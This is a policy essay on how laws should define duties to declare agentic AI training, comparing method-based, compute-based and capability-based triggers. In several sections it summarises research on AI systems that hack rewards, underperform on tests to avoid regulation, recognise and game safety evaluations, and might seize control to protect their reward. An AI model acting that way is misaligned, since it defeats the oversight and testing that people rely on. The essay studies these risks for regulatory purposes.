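# Should AI developers declare agentic training by method or by capability?

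## What a declaration duty is and what can trigger it

An AI agent is a software system, built around a model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human help. It might read a bug report, search the code, write a fix, run the tests and try again when they fail. Agentic training is training that makes a model better at pursuing goals in this way, usually with tools. Some laws and proposals would require developers to tell a public authority about such training or the models it produces. A declaration duty is a legal duty to do so, and its trigger is the fact that makes it apply.

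A trigger can be based on how a developer trains a model, how much computation the training uses, or what the trained model can do. Most statutes on advanced models use computation, as the American think tank Third Way notes. The best trigger for agents depends on when each fact becomes known, who can check it, and how easily a developer can avoid triggering the duty.

### How developers make an agent

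In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, code and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

Post-training is all the training that follows this first large run. In supervised training, the developer supplies examples of good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that earn reward. The reward can come from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program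 passes its tests. Agentic RL applies the same method to whole tasks. *LoongSage* (2026), a paper on software for training agents, distinguishes it by its reward, which depends on whether the model completed a task rather than on whether a single response was correct. The developer therefore has to provide a live environment for the model to act in, and an early action may affect the outcome only much later.

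Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for a current model of this type. The company pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), then ran a stage it calls midtraining on material that included software engineering and command-line work. A short supervised phase then taught the model response formats and the syntax for calling tools. During the four weeks of RL that followed, the model made over 100 million attempts at tasks from a pool of nearly one million. In a typical software task, it received a code repository and a description of a change, and automatic tests checked whether it had succeeded. The median attempt lasted about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% ran for more than an hour. Reflection separately trained a second expert model for safe behaviour and merged the two through a form of distillation (training one model on the outputs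 of another).

The last step happens outside the model. Developers or their customers add software, known as scaffolding, that connects the model to a browser, a memory or a computer interface and lets it plan and act.

Agentic ability does not come from the RL stage alone. *SPT* (2026) compared three versions of a 360-million-parameter model: one with no midtraining, one midtrained on general data and one midtrained on texts about skills for agents. All three then went through the same supervised training and the same RL, which covered mathematics and instruction-following but not tool use. The version trained on the skills texts scored best on all four agent benchmarks. This result is weak evidence about a model more than a thousand times the size, but Beam also gained agentic skill from training aimed at something else. Its score on a web-browsing benchmark rose from 50.1 to 57.9 over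 a stretch of RL that contained no search or browsing tasks.

### Declaring, licensing and banning

A declaration duty requires a developer to inform the authority. Under a licensing rule the developer must also wait for permission, and under a ban it cannot get permission. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a scheme that is almost purely a declaration duty, a national registry of the most advanced models that Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed in 2023. Developers would disclose the computation and data behind a model, its size, the tests they had run and what they knew of its capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. Only the government would see the filings, and developers would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent ones. According to *AI Model Registries* (2024), the United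 States, the EU and China had all begun some form of mandatory registration by 2024, but their governments still learned too little from it about the capabilities, computation and security of frontier models.

Licensing goes further than a declaration duty, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers requiring a licence before wide deployment and before development. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. US and EU law include examples of reporting duties, licences and bans, several of which appear in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the legal research group LawAI. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US presidential order that a later administration rescinded, required companies to report on certain models. The US Toxic Substances Control Act forbids manufacturing a new chemical without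 a licence. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people.

A registry can come close to a licensing system in which every applicant receives a licence by default. Under Hadfield's scheme, for example, commercial buyers would have to verify a model's registration, and the government could halt deployment by suspending that registration.

A declaration duty can have a less precise trigger than a licence requirement or a ban because applying it unnecessarily does less harm. A developer who files an unnecessary declaration loses some staff time, whereas one who waits for an unnecessary licence may lose months. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue more generally that lawmakers should attach light, reversible requirements to crude measures of risk and keep more burdensome ones for better measures.

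### Three kinds of trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a regulatory threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity faces more scrutiny. American bank regulation sets such a threshold at $250 billion in assets, and toy safety law sets one at 100 parts per million of lead.

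Threshold rules are always imperfect, they argue, for two reasons. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold is a single point, so two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of it. A threshold also has to rest on something measurable, even when nobody can fully measure the underlying risk. They advise starting with the rule's purpose, choosing the quantity closest to that purpose, and then considering when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

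They sort possible thresholds by properties of the developer, the cost of training, the model and its impact on the public. Training technique is not on the list, perhaps because it is a category and can't be measured against a threshold. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) does include it. The paper separates how a system is made from what it is used for and what it can do, and its first example of a technique that a law could name is reinforcement learning. Use is a poor trigger for a general-purpose agent, which can do almost any task. That leaves technique and capability as possible triggers, to which legislators have added computation.

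A method-based trigger depends on how a developer trains a model, for example by RL on long tasks. A capability-based trigger depends on what tests show the trained model can do. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, a common threshold in American texts.

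| | Method-based trigger | Compute threshold | Capability-based trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the fact becomes known | Before training, though plans can change during the run | Before training as an estimate, at the end as a total | Partly during training, fully only afterwards |
| Who can check it | The developer, and outsiders who can inspect code and training records | The developer, and the company that supplies the chips | Anyone with access to the model and a sound test |
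| What it leaves out | Agents that come from a different technique | Efficient training methods, and computation and tools added at use | Abilities that the tests miss or fail to bring out |

Compute is the easiest of the three to verify from outside. Heim and Koessler point out that a chip supplier can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or the data. Schuett also rates technique as easy to establish because the relevant information is easy to obtain. That is true for the developer, who chose the technique, but much less so for an authority that sees only the finished product. Citing an earlier AI policy in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not. A method-based trigger without inspections is highly vulnerable to this problem.

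Training-compute thresholds miss more now than when lawmakers first adopted them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that used RL to learn to reason before answering. It outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models also improve with more compute at the time of use, which a training threshold does not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the trigger on a property of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. Bommasani and colleagues doubt the usual company-level measures, because a small firm can build an influential model.

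A compute threshold must also specify what to count, including whether the total covers failed runs or the computation that produced artificial training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because later training usually added only about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That argument is now weaker. Beam's pre-training occupied 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, and its RL occupied 10,500 chips for four weeks. Chip time is only a rough guide to the number of operations, but a count that stopped at pre-training would omit the stage in which Reflection did most of the work of turning Beam into an agent.

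### The timing problem

Before a large run, a company chooses its training methods and plans its computation, if only to budget for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that developers often discover what a system can do only after training or even deploying it, whereas a compute threshold can prompt a risk assessment before the run begins. A trigger based on measured capability therefore cannot make a developer declare a run in advance, only a trained model or, at best, a partly trained one. By then it may be too late to impose obligations that apply during training, such as keeping careful records of the training data.

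The contrast is less sharp in practice. Developers test intermediate versions during training. Beam, for example, solved 35% of the problems on a software benchmark on its first attempt when its RL was 79% complete, and 41% at the end. A law could apply the duty to the first intermediate version that crosses a capability threshold. Capability can also rise after training ends, because better scaffolding or more time to think can improve a model's performance without changing its parameters.

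Methods can also change during training. Reflection AI changed the mix of RL tasks five times during the run. For about a quarter of the run, the model trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and then for a shorter period only on software engineering. Reflection AI added harder software tasks when the run was 83% complete. A declaration that accurately described the tasks in one phase would have been wrong in the next. A method-based duty therefore needs either a broad description at the start or an obligation to amend the declaration.

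### Missed cases, false alarms and two ways around a rule

A trigger can miss a run or model that the duty was meant to cover, or it can cover one that needs no attention, which is a false alarm. Lawyers call such rules under-inclusive and over-inclusive, respectively. Schuett finds both errors in triggers based on technique and in those based on capability. For instance, a rule that named RL would cover harmless game-playing programs and overlook risks from other techniques. Raising a compute threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases.

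A declaration rule can miss some cases because of drafting mistakes and others because of how developers respond to it. Those responses expose a different weakness in triggers based on method than in triggers based on capability.

Relabeling means describing or redesigning a training stage so that it falls outside the technique named in a rule. Suppose a law requires a declaration for "reinforcement learning on tasks longer than an hour". A company lets its model attempt 50,000 such tasks, keeps the records of the successful attempts, and trains the next version to reproduce them. It calls this supervised training and files no declaration. The model has still learned from trial and error, because selecting the successful attempts serves as the reward. The company need not be acting in bad faith. Beam's supervised phase also used records that an earlier version of the model had generated and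 that Reflection had filtered for correctness.

A model underperforms when it scores lower on a test than it could, whatever the cause. Suppose the law instead covers any model that completes half of a fixed set of day-long office tasks. The developer tests its model with a tight time limit and no way to keep notes, records 44%, and files no declaration. A customer then lets the model keep notes and gives it more time, and it completes 60%. The developer's test fell short on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, so measured capability is uncertain even when everyone involved is honest. Deliberate manipulation could produce the same low score, and Heim and Koessler expect that a developer could adjust a benchmark score to avoid regulation without giving up much real capability. The model's own behaviour may also lower its score. The *International AI Safety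 Report 2026* records that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A compute trigger has a similar weakness, since a company can plan a training run to finish just under the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this matters less because, with a given architecture and algorithm, using less compute also means getting a less capable model. Their argument weakens as developers find ways to get more capability from less training.

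Lawmakers can also combine triggers. A duty that applies when either of two facts is present misses fewer cases but produces more false alarms. Requiring both facts reduces false alarms, which is why Schuett favours definitions with several elements. But it also means a developer can avoid the duty by getting around just one of them, so a rule that requires both RL and a high test score wouldn't cover a model that lacks either.

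## The 2024 proposal to restrict long-term planning agents by their design

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The proposal combines two triggers, one based on a system's design and one based on the resources behind it. Michael Cohen is an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. His co-authors were Noam Kolt, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gillian Hadfield, who had also proposed the national registry of models. A ban goes well beyond a declaration duty, but the proposal also includes a reporting rule, and its definition of an agent could serve a declaration duty because it describes a design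 without naming a technique.

### The definition

A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. In a September 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US policy organisation, Cohen called RL agents with long horizons the central example of an LTPA in current research. The *Science* article gives the example of an RL agent whose reward is money and whose task is to maximise profit on an online retail platform. A program that used no RL but searched through possible plans and chose the one most likely to achieve a distant goal would also fit the definition.

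The proposal's use of the word "designed" makes relabeling harder than it would be under a rule that names reinforcement learning. A company that trains a model on records of an earlier version's successful attempts can truthfully say that it used supervised training. A regulator could answer that the company selected the examples because the plans in them worked, so it designed the whole procedure to produce effective plans. The company might reply that its algorithm only copies examples. They would then be disputing what "designed" means, and the evidence would be the company's training objective, its rules for selecting data and its internal documents.

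The definition also gives no figure for a "long" horizon, although Cohen thinks an agent's danger depends greatly on its horizon. He has proposed a safer RL agent, called Boxed Myopic AI, that works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only its reward for the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may be able to predict how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects can't change its reward. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for some commercial uses. Most real agents fall between this one and an agent that plans over years. The median attempt in Beam's RL lasted about 12 minutes, and it is unclear whether that counts as long under the definition.

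### From reward to the failure of tests

The argument for the ban starts from an agent that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. While the retail agent is weak, it can get more reward only by setting better prices or choosing better stock. A much more capable agent could also consider interfering with the process that issues its reward. People might withhold that reward, so the agent has an incentive to stop them if it can. Even after it took control, some risk of interruption would remain, and it could always use more resources to reduce that risk. Cohen therefore expects a sufficiently advanced agent to try to eliminate any threat to its reward, including human control.

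Cohen's conclusion depends on conditions from a 2022 paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and it must seek out information when doing so is worth the effort. It must be unable to rule out that tampering with its reward signal would increase its reward, and it must be able to test that possibility without losing much. A takeover must also be possible. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from RL agents to all LTPAs, which is plausible because people who can switch an agent off are an obstacle to almost any long-term plan.

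Testing such an agent for safety is either dangerous or unreliable. If the test offers a real opportunity to escape human control, the agent may take it and succeed. If the opportunity is fake, an agent that notices has good reason to behave well, because it must pass the test to be released. Cohen adds that even if researchers published hundreds of papers showing that the method works on the best agents of the day, it would still fail on the first agent able to recognise the test. He concludes that regulators cannot rely on tests to clear highly capable LTPAs and must look at their design.

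This is a strong argument against exempting a model because of good test results, but a much weaker one against using tests at all. If a model attempts to escape in a simulation or completes a dangerous task, that is real evidence, and a law could let such a result trigger a duty. Low scores on capability tests are as suspect as good behaviour on safety tests, since an agent that expects a high score to bring restrictions has a reason to underperform. The argument also applies only to agents capable enough to recognise a test and act on that knowledge, so ordinary test results remain useful for weaker agents.

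### Resources in place of test scores

If tests cannot establish which agents are too capable, a regulator needs another measure, and the *Science* article uses training resources. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the article's recommendation that regulators treat a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it with enough resources that it could potentially have the dangerous capabilities. A developer could not avoid the rule by showing that its model had failed a capability test, because the rule depends on what a system trained on that scale might be able to do.

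In the interview, Cohen said a government might apply this by listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control, then estimating the resources and the type of training needed to produce them. Developers could build what they liked below that level but could not build LTPAs above it. He suggested training compute as a rough measure but did not commit to a number, saying the safe limit might have an exponent in the twenties or perhaps the thirties. That range runs from well below the common American threshold of 10^26 FLOP to well above it. Osogami observes that training compute is the only specific criterion in the article. The proposal therefore has the usual weaknesses of compute thresholds.

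The ban would apply only to systems that meet both conditions. A planning program trained on a laptop would be legal, as would an enormous model that only imitated people, but a model of that scale trained to complete long tasks would be banned.

To prevent unlawful development of LTPAs, Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. For the reports to serve that purpose, developers would have to disclose what resources they have and what they are training their systems to do. Developers know both before training begins, but a regulator without access to code and training records would mostly have to trust their account of what the training is for.

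Cohen accepts that the ban would also catch harmless systems. He thinks that some LTPAs could in principle be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to identify or build them, and that governments cannot safely wait until somebody does. A ban would deny people the benefits of every harmless system it caught, which is a serious harm. A definition with terms as uncertain as "designed" and "long" therefore suits a declaration duty, where false alarms do little harm, better than the ban for which Cohen and his co-authors wrote it.

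### The exemption for imitation

In the interview, Cohen said he would exempt systems that are "basically like pure human imitations", however capable they become. He and Hutter, a researcher at Google DeepMind, make the full case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They start by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Better training should make the imitation more accurate and this outcome less likely.

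The first premise is less secure than it looks. No human has ever been able to take control of everyone else, so we cannot tell from history what people would do with that ability. Some would surely use it. The argument is more convincing if an imitator also has roughly human abilities, and Cohen does expect it to act no more competently than the people it copies, even if predicting their actions takes superhuman calculation.

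David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raised a different objection. People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well may have to learn a planning process of its own, which might then pursue its goals much further than a person would. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to account for all of its training data. They argue that the hypothesis that people act ordinarily in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few would be strangely complicated, especially as no human in the data has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world.

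They also answer the concern that an imitator might contain a hidden agent that copies people during training and pursues its own goals after release. They argue that during training, the hidden agent's only useful function would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends partly on the network's architecture. Still, they advise regulators to treat imitation learners differently from LTPAs, partly because burdensome rules for safer systems could delay the restrictions they consider essential.

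Even if they are right, the exemption covers few of the models that companies sell. In the interview, Cohen described current language models as an "unholy hybrid". He said their strength came from imitating human text, but any model trained with RL from human feedback was technically a reinforcement learner, though not a very strong one. This description was reasonable in September 2024, but it fits a model such as Beam less well, since Reflection AI used more chips for RL than for pre-training.

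*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the imitative part of a hybrid can restrain the rest. When developers apply RL to a language model, they commonly penalise it for moving too far from the original, imitative model. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which becomes large if the new model often does things to which the original gave very low probability. The paper proves that this penalty can fail when the original is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns some weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave and more weight to simpler ones.

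The proof starts with any hypothesis about human behaviour and adds an exception saying that, after some event that has never happened before, the person will do whatever brings nearly maximal reward. The original and altered versions make identical predictions about everything so far, so past data cannot favour either one. The altered version starts with less weight only because it takes a longer program to write down. If the extra length is Δ bits, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. An RL agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward almost without restraint, with a total KL penalty of at most a fixed multiple of Δ.

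That penalty can be small. Δ is the sum of a constant and the lengths of the shortest programs that specify the goal, the event and one number used in the search for a plan. A very short program can specify "maximise total reward", and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. As training data grows, the remaining unprecedented events become more complex, but extraordinarily slowly.

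The theorem shows that a bad policy can exist within the limit, but not whether RL would find one. Real language models also only approximate the ideal imitator. In an experiment with the open model Mixtral-8x7B, the researchers found that an RL agent did exploit the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They described the results as bad but not catastrophic, and considered the systems of the time too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. The result gives legislators a good reason not to exempt a model merely because its developer kept it close to an imitative one.

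The exemption also needs a rule for retraining exempt models. Cohen thinks it plausible that someone could retrain a powerful imitator towards another objective and unlock abilities far beyond those it had shown. If such retraining were cheap, an exempt model would be one of the resources needed to build an LTPA. Developers would have a commercial reason to try it. In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen (2026) listed imitation, short horizons and a form of built-in pessimism as possible solutions, but said that all of them appear to make systems less capable. He concluded that countries would need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

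### How RL-trained models have behaved

The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) disputes the account of RL in the *Science* article, published the same month. It points out that in psychology, a reward is something that makes the preceding response more likely. The animal or machine need not want the reward or even know about it. The post argues that a system built to value reward for its own sake would do its job no better and might be distracted by looking for reward elsewhere. Cohen, however, expects that in complicated environments, an agent that actively works out what produces reward should outperform one that does not. The disagreement is partly empirical, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence.

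Several of them support the first part of Cohen's argument. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that outcome-based RL is the main cause of reward-seeking, because paying attention to the grader is a reliable way to score well on almost any task. It cites Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who found that OpenAI's o3 reasoned more and more about how it would be graded over the course of an RL run aimed at capabilities. It also cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that advanced models trained by RL on coding tasks sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. These models had at least learned to think about their graders, which goes beyond the simple strengthening of responses that the blog post describes.

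*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this more directly. Its researchers designed four training games, each with a different loophole, and did not tell the models to exploit the loopholes. One game let a model tamper with its reward, and another let it exploit its role in evaluating its own work. The models often learned to use the loopholes. Because the researchers built them in, the experiments cannot establish how often this happens in commercial training, but they show that RL can teach the behaviour without instruction.

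There is less evidence that cheating on tasks leads a model to resist human control. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through RL alone. It used its tricks in particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but its behaviour hardly generalised beyond taking easy opportunities for reward, and it did not become broadly hostile or deceptive. By contrast, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had found that training on real coding environments led to strong and consistent misalignment. But they had also trained their model on artificial documents about reward hacking, so RL was not the only influence.

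Supervised training can also cause harmful behavior. The same article describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to reproduce examples of insecure code. The models began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to say that humans should be enslaved. This shows why a law should not extend Cohen and Hutter's exemption to all supervised training. It doesn't refute their argument, because they defend the accurate imitation of people in general, not of a narrow set of bad examples.

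It is also uncertain how far ahead such models plan. A developer may give rewards only within short episodes, but the trained model may still pursue goals beyond them. Anders and Alex suggest in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* that a model early in RL might seek reward for every copy that shares its parameters, because human writing often treats all copies of a model as a single AI. This is conjecture, but if it is right, the length of the training tasks would be a poor guide to how far ahead the resulting agent plans, and a developer could honestly declare a short planning horizon and be wrong.

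The evidence so far supports concern about RL on long tasks, but it does not show that current models will seize control to protect their rewards. Cohen's prediction concerns much more capable agents, so evidence from today's models cannot refute it. A ban therefore has to rest largely on the theoretical argument. Requiring developers to declare this training needs much less justification, and the evidence that RL can teach models to exploit their graders already gives regulators a good reason to want to know when it is used.

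### Osogami's limit on unsupervised actions

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, shares the concern about long-term planning agents but proposes instead to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human supervision, however its developers built it. He proposes this partly because computation at the time of use plays a growing role, but he also rejects a threshold on that computation. An agent can store the results of one session and use them in the next, so it is unclear where a single run begins and ends, and several people may be running the same agent in parallel.

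His basic rule resembles a proof by induction. If experience has shown that every sequence of up to T−1 actions carries very low risk, then an agent may take T actions. Suppose experience has shown this for sequences of up to 100 actions. After 100 actions, the world should still be in a reasonably normal state, so one more action that is harmless in normal conditions should be harmless then too, and the regulator can allow 101. After enough experience with 101, it can allow 102. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing its task can consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

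The rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that no single permitted action can cause a catastrophe from a normal state, which means excluding actions such as launching a nuclear weapon. The second is that the shorter sequence leaves the world in a normal state. Osogami acknowledges that these assumptions need evidence and do not hold for every set of actions.

In mathematics, one proof of the step from T−1 to T covers every number, but here each step needs new evidence. If a regulator raised the limit by one action every month, going from 100 actions to 1,000 would take 75 years. Osogami intends his rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but few governments would probably accept that pace. Larger steps would weaken the reasoning. He compares his rule with a compute limit that rises from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in one step. An equivalent step for an agent would be from 100 actions to 1,000,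 and evidence that one additional action is safe is little evidence that another 900 would be.

The evidence for each step also comes from watching agents behave well, and Cohen distrusts such evidence. Osogami himself warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a particular date, and a record of safe 100-action sequences would not expose such an agent. The limit would still restrict what the agent could do before a person next checked its work, which is an advantage over a rule that relies on tests alone.

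Counting the actions would be difficult too. Osogami suggests leaving out internal reasoning and counting only actions with tangible effects, such as requests to other software. But one request can start a program that performs thousands of operations. Under his scheme, developers or the companies that deploy the agents would define both the permitted actions and the method of counting, which could let them do something very like relabeling. His objection to measuring computation at the time of use also applies to his proposal. If an agent saves its notes and a person approves another 100 actions without reading them, the second sequence is a continuation of the first.

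Groups of agents pose a similar problem, since a company could divide a long task among many agents that each stay within the limit. Osogami would count their connected actions together and require cooperating agents to share information about what they have done. He has no solution for agents that work together by chance.

Developers or deployers would submit a list of the actions an agent may take, its limit on unsupervised actions, an explanation of how they count those actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The authority would then decide whether to allow deployment, so this is a licensing scheme. The same limit could instead trigger a duty to declare, for example for any agent allowed more than 200 unsupervised actions. The deployer would know this figure in advance because it sets the limit, and an inspector could check it against the agent's logs. The duty would cover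 agents whose abilities came from scaffolding or extra computation at the time of use.

Another problem is that the limit applies to agents in operation, so a regulator would learn nothing about a training run until the developer was ready to deploy the resulting model. To get earlier notice, lawmakers would have to base the rule on the number of actions a model takes in each attempt during training, and they would again have to specify which kinds of training it covers.

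## What published agent-training recipes show about naming a technique

A method-based trigger for agents would most naturally name reinforcement learning (RL), because most developers of leading agents use it. Several developers have published recipes detailed enough to test such a rule. Almost all of these recipes use RL somewhere, but often to train a different model from the one people use. Two research groups have also greatly improved a model's agentic skill without an RL stage of their own.

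### Learning from a stronger model's work

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares RL and supervised training on the same model. DeepSeek first used RL to teach a large model to reason about mathematics, code and science, rewarding it for correct final answers. One version, R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to RL, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The full R1 alternated supervised training with RL. For its main supervised stage, DeepSeek had a version already trained with RL answer each reasoning question several times, and kept only the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, translation and other subjects.

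DeepSeek then trained smaller open models on these 800,000 examples, with no RL stage. For comparison, it trained a separate copy of one of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of RL instead. The version trained on R1's examples outscored the RL version by 72.6% to 47.0% on AIME, 62.1% to 55.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 57.2% to 40.2% on a programming benchmark. A rule naming RL would therefore apply only to the weaker of the two Qwen models.

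The stronger model still depended on RL, because its reasoning examples came from an RL-trained teacher model. DeepSeek adds that an RL stage could substantially improve the distilled models, and that going beyond the best existing abilities may require larger-scale RL. Both Qwen models were tested on reasoning, not agent tasks, and most of the 800,000 examples were single question-and-answer pairs. A rule limited to agentic RL would not cover either Qwen model or R1.

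*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to agents with only 78 examples. The researchers took 60 tasks from the work of real developers and researchers and based another 18 on changes to popular software projects. Four doctoral students worked through the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5, which could use command-line tools, and kept trying until they succeeded. The researchers then trained GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, to reproduce the records of this work. Its average score on AgencyBench, a set of long software and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same model trained on 10,000 examples from an existing dataset for coding agents reached only 47.8%.

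The gain was much smaller on a group of coding, science and customer-service benchmarks run without the command-line tools, where the average rose from 48.7% to 50.0%. The paper's sample task, building a web version of the board game Gomoku, also appears in AgencyBench, so the headline result may partly reflect practice on very similar tasks. Even so, a few million tokens of supervised training made a large difference to at least one kind of agentic work.

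A rule naming RL would not cover that training, though it would have covered OpenAI's training of the teacher, GPT-5. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more RL. Much of the skill GPT-5 showed in the 78 records therefore probably came from RL. LIMI also built on whatever training GLM-4.5 had already received.

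Hiding a teacher model's reasoning may not keep other developers from copying its skills. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) reports that a student model already trained to reason can learn to handle long tasks from the teacher's actions alone. A rule that covers only the company that ran the RL will therefore provide little information about which other models acquire the resulting skills.

### Agent data before post-training

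In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba moved agent data to an earlier stage of training. They took a pre-trained Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and continued training it to predict the next token on about 300 billion more tokens of agent data and reasoning text. They then applied supervised training and no RL.

The researchers generated much of the new data with language models. In one method, a model read a question and wrote a plan and a first tool call, but the call was never executed. Another method started from records of earlier attempts at a task. For each step, a model proposed alternative actions, and the researchers compiled a document that listed the options, named the one the agent had chosen and gave the real response to it. The document ended by stating whether the whole attempt had been correct.

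RL turns an attempt's success or failure into a reward. Here that information is part of the text, and the model learns to predict records of both failed and successful attempts. The model still receives information about which choices worked, but no algorithm pushes it towards the successful attempts, so this is not RL in the usual sense.

The finished model, AgentFounder-30B, scored 39.9% on the English version of BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. A model given the same supervised training without the extra stage scored 28.6%. Across three sets of supervised data and four benchmarks, the extra stage added about six percentage points on average. Alibaba's ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size, given the same kinds of tools, scored only 0.5% on BrowseComp, so supervised training alone had already produced a large gain. AgentFounder also beat DeepSeek-V3.1,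 the best open model it was compared with, which scored 30.0%, but not OpenAI's Deep Research, which scored 51.5%.

RL may still have contributed indirectly. The data included attempts that developers had discarded from earlier post-training, and Su and colleagues note that RL runs can supply a steady stream of search results. They do not measure how much this material helped. Either way, a rule naming RL would miss AgentFounder's training, as would a rule that covers supervised post-training but not the earlier stage.

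Leading open developers have since adopted early agent data too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adding it during midtraining to improve coding. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes adding records of agents at work as soon as training moved to longer texts. Both developers also used RL later.

### When only the teachers learn by RL

DeepSeek's training of V4 makes it harder to say what counts as RL. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each first by supervised training and then by RL. It had followed this step with another RL stage that mixed the subjects when training its previous model, but for V4 it "entirely replaced" that stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers.

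In on-policy distillation, the student model makes its own attempts instead of learning from text that the teacher wrote. At each token, the training compares the student's probabilities for what comes next with the teacher's, and moves the student's closer. DeepSeek's objective is to minimise

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ),

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ is the weight given to that specialist. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that developers use to keep an RL model close to the original. The student learns to act as the relevant specialist would in the situations that the student itself gets into.

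This resembles RL in that the model learns from its own attempts, but the formula doesn't measure whether an attempt succeeded. Programmers can also implement it with RL software. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that earlier projects took the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probability for each chosen token. They used this number as the "advantage", which in RL determines how much to strengthen or weaken a choice. DeepSeek instead compared probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because that made training more stable. Two developers could therefore pursue the same objective, one with an RL algorithm and one without. A statute would cover both developers if it defined RL as learning from a model's own attempts, but neither if it required a reward for completing the task.

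V4 was a strong agent for its time. It solved 80.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, against 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 67.9%, against 75.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These scores show that a leading model can be trained without a final RL stage, but not which method is better, because DeepSeek does not report results for a V4 that kept that stage.

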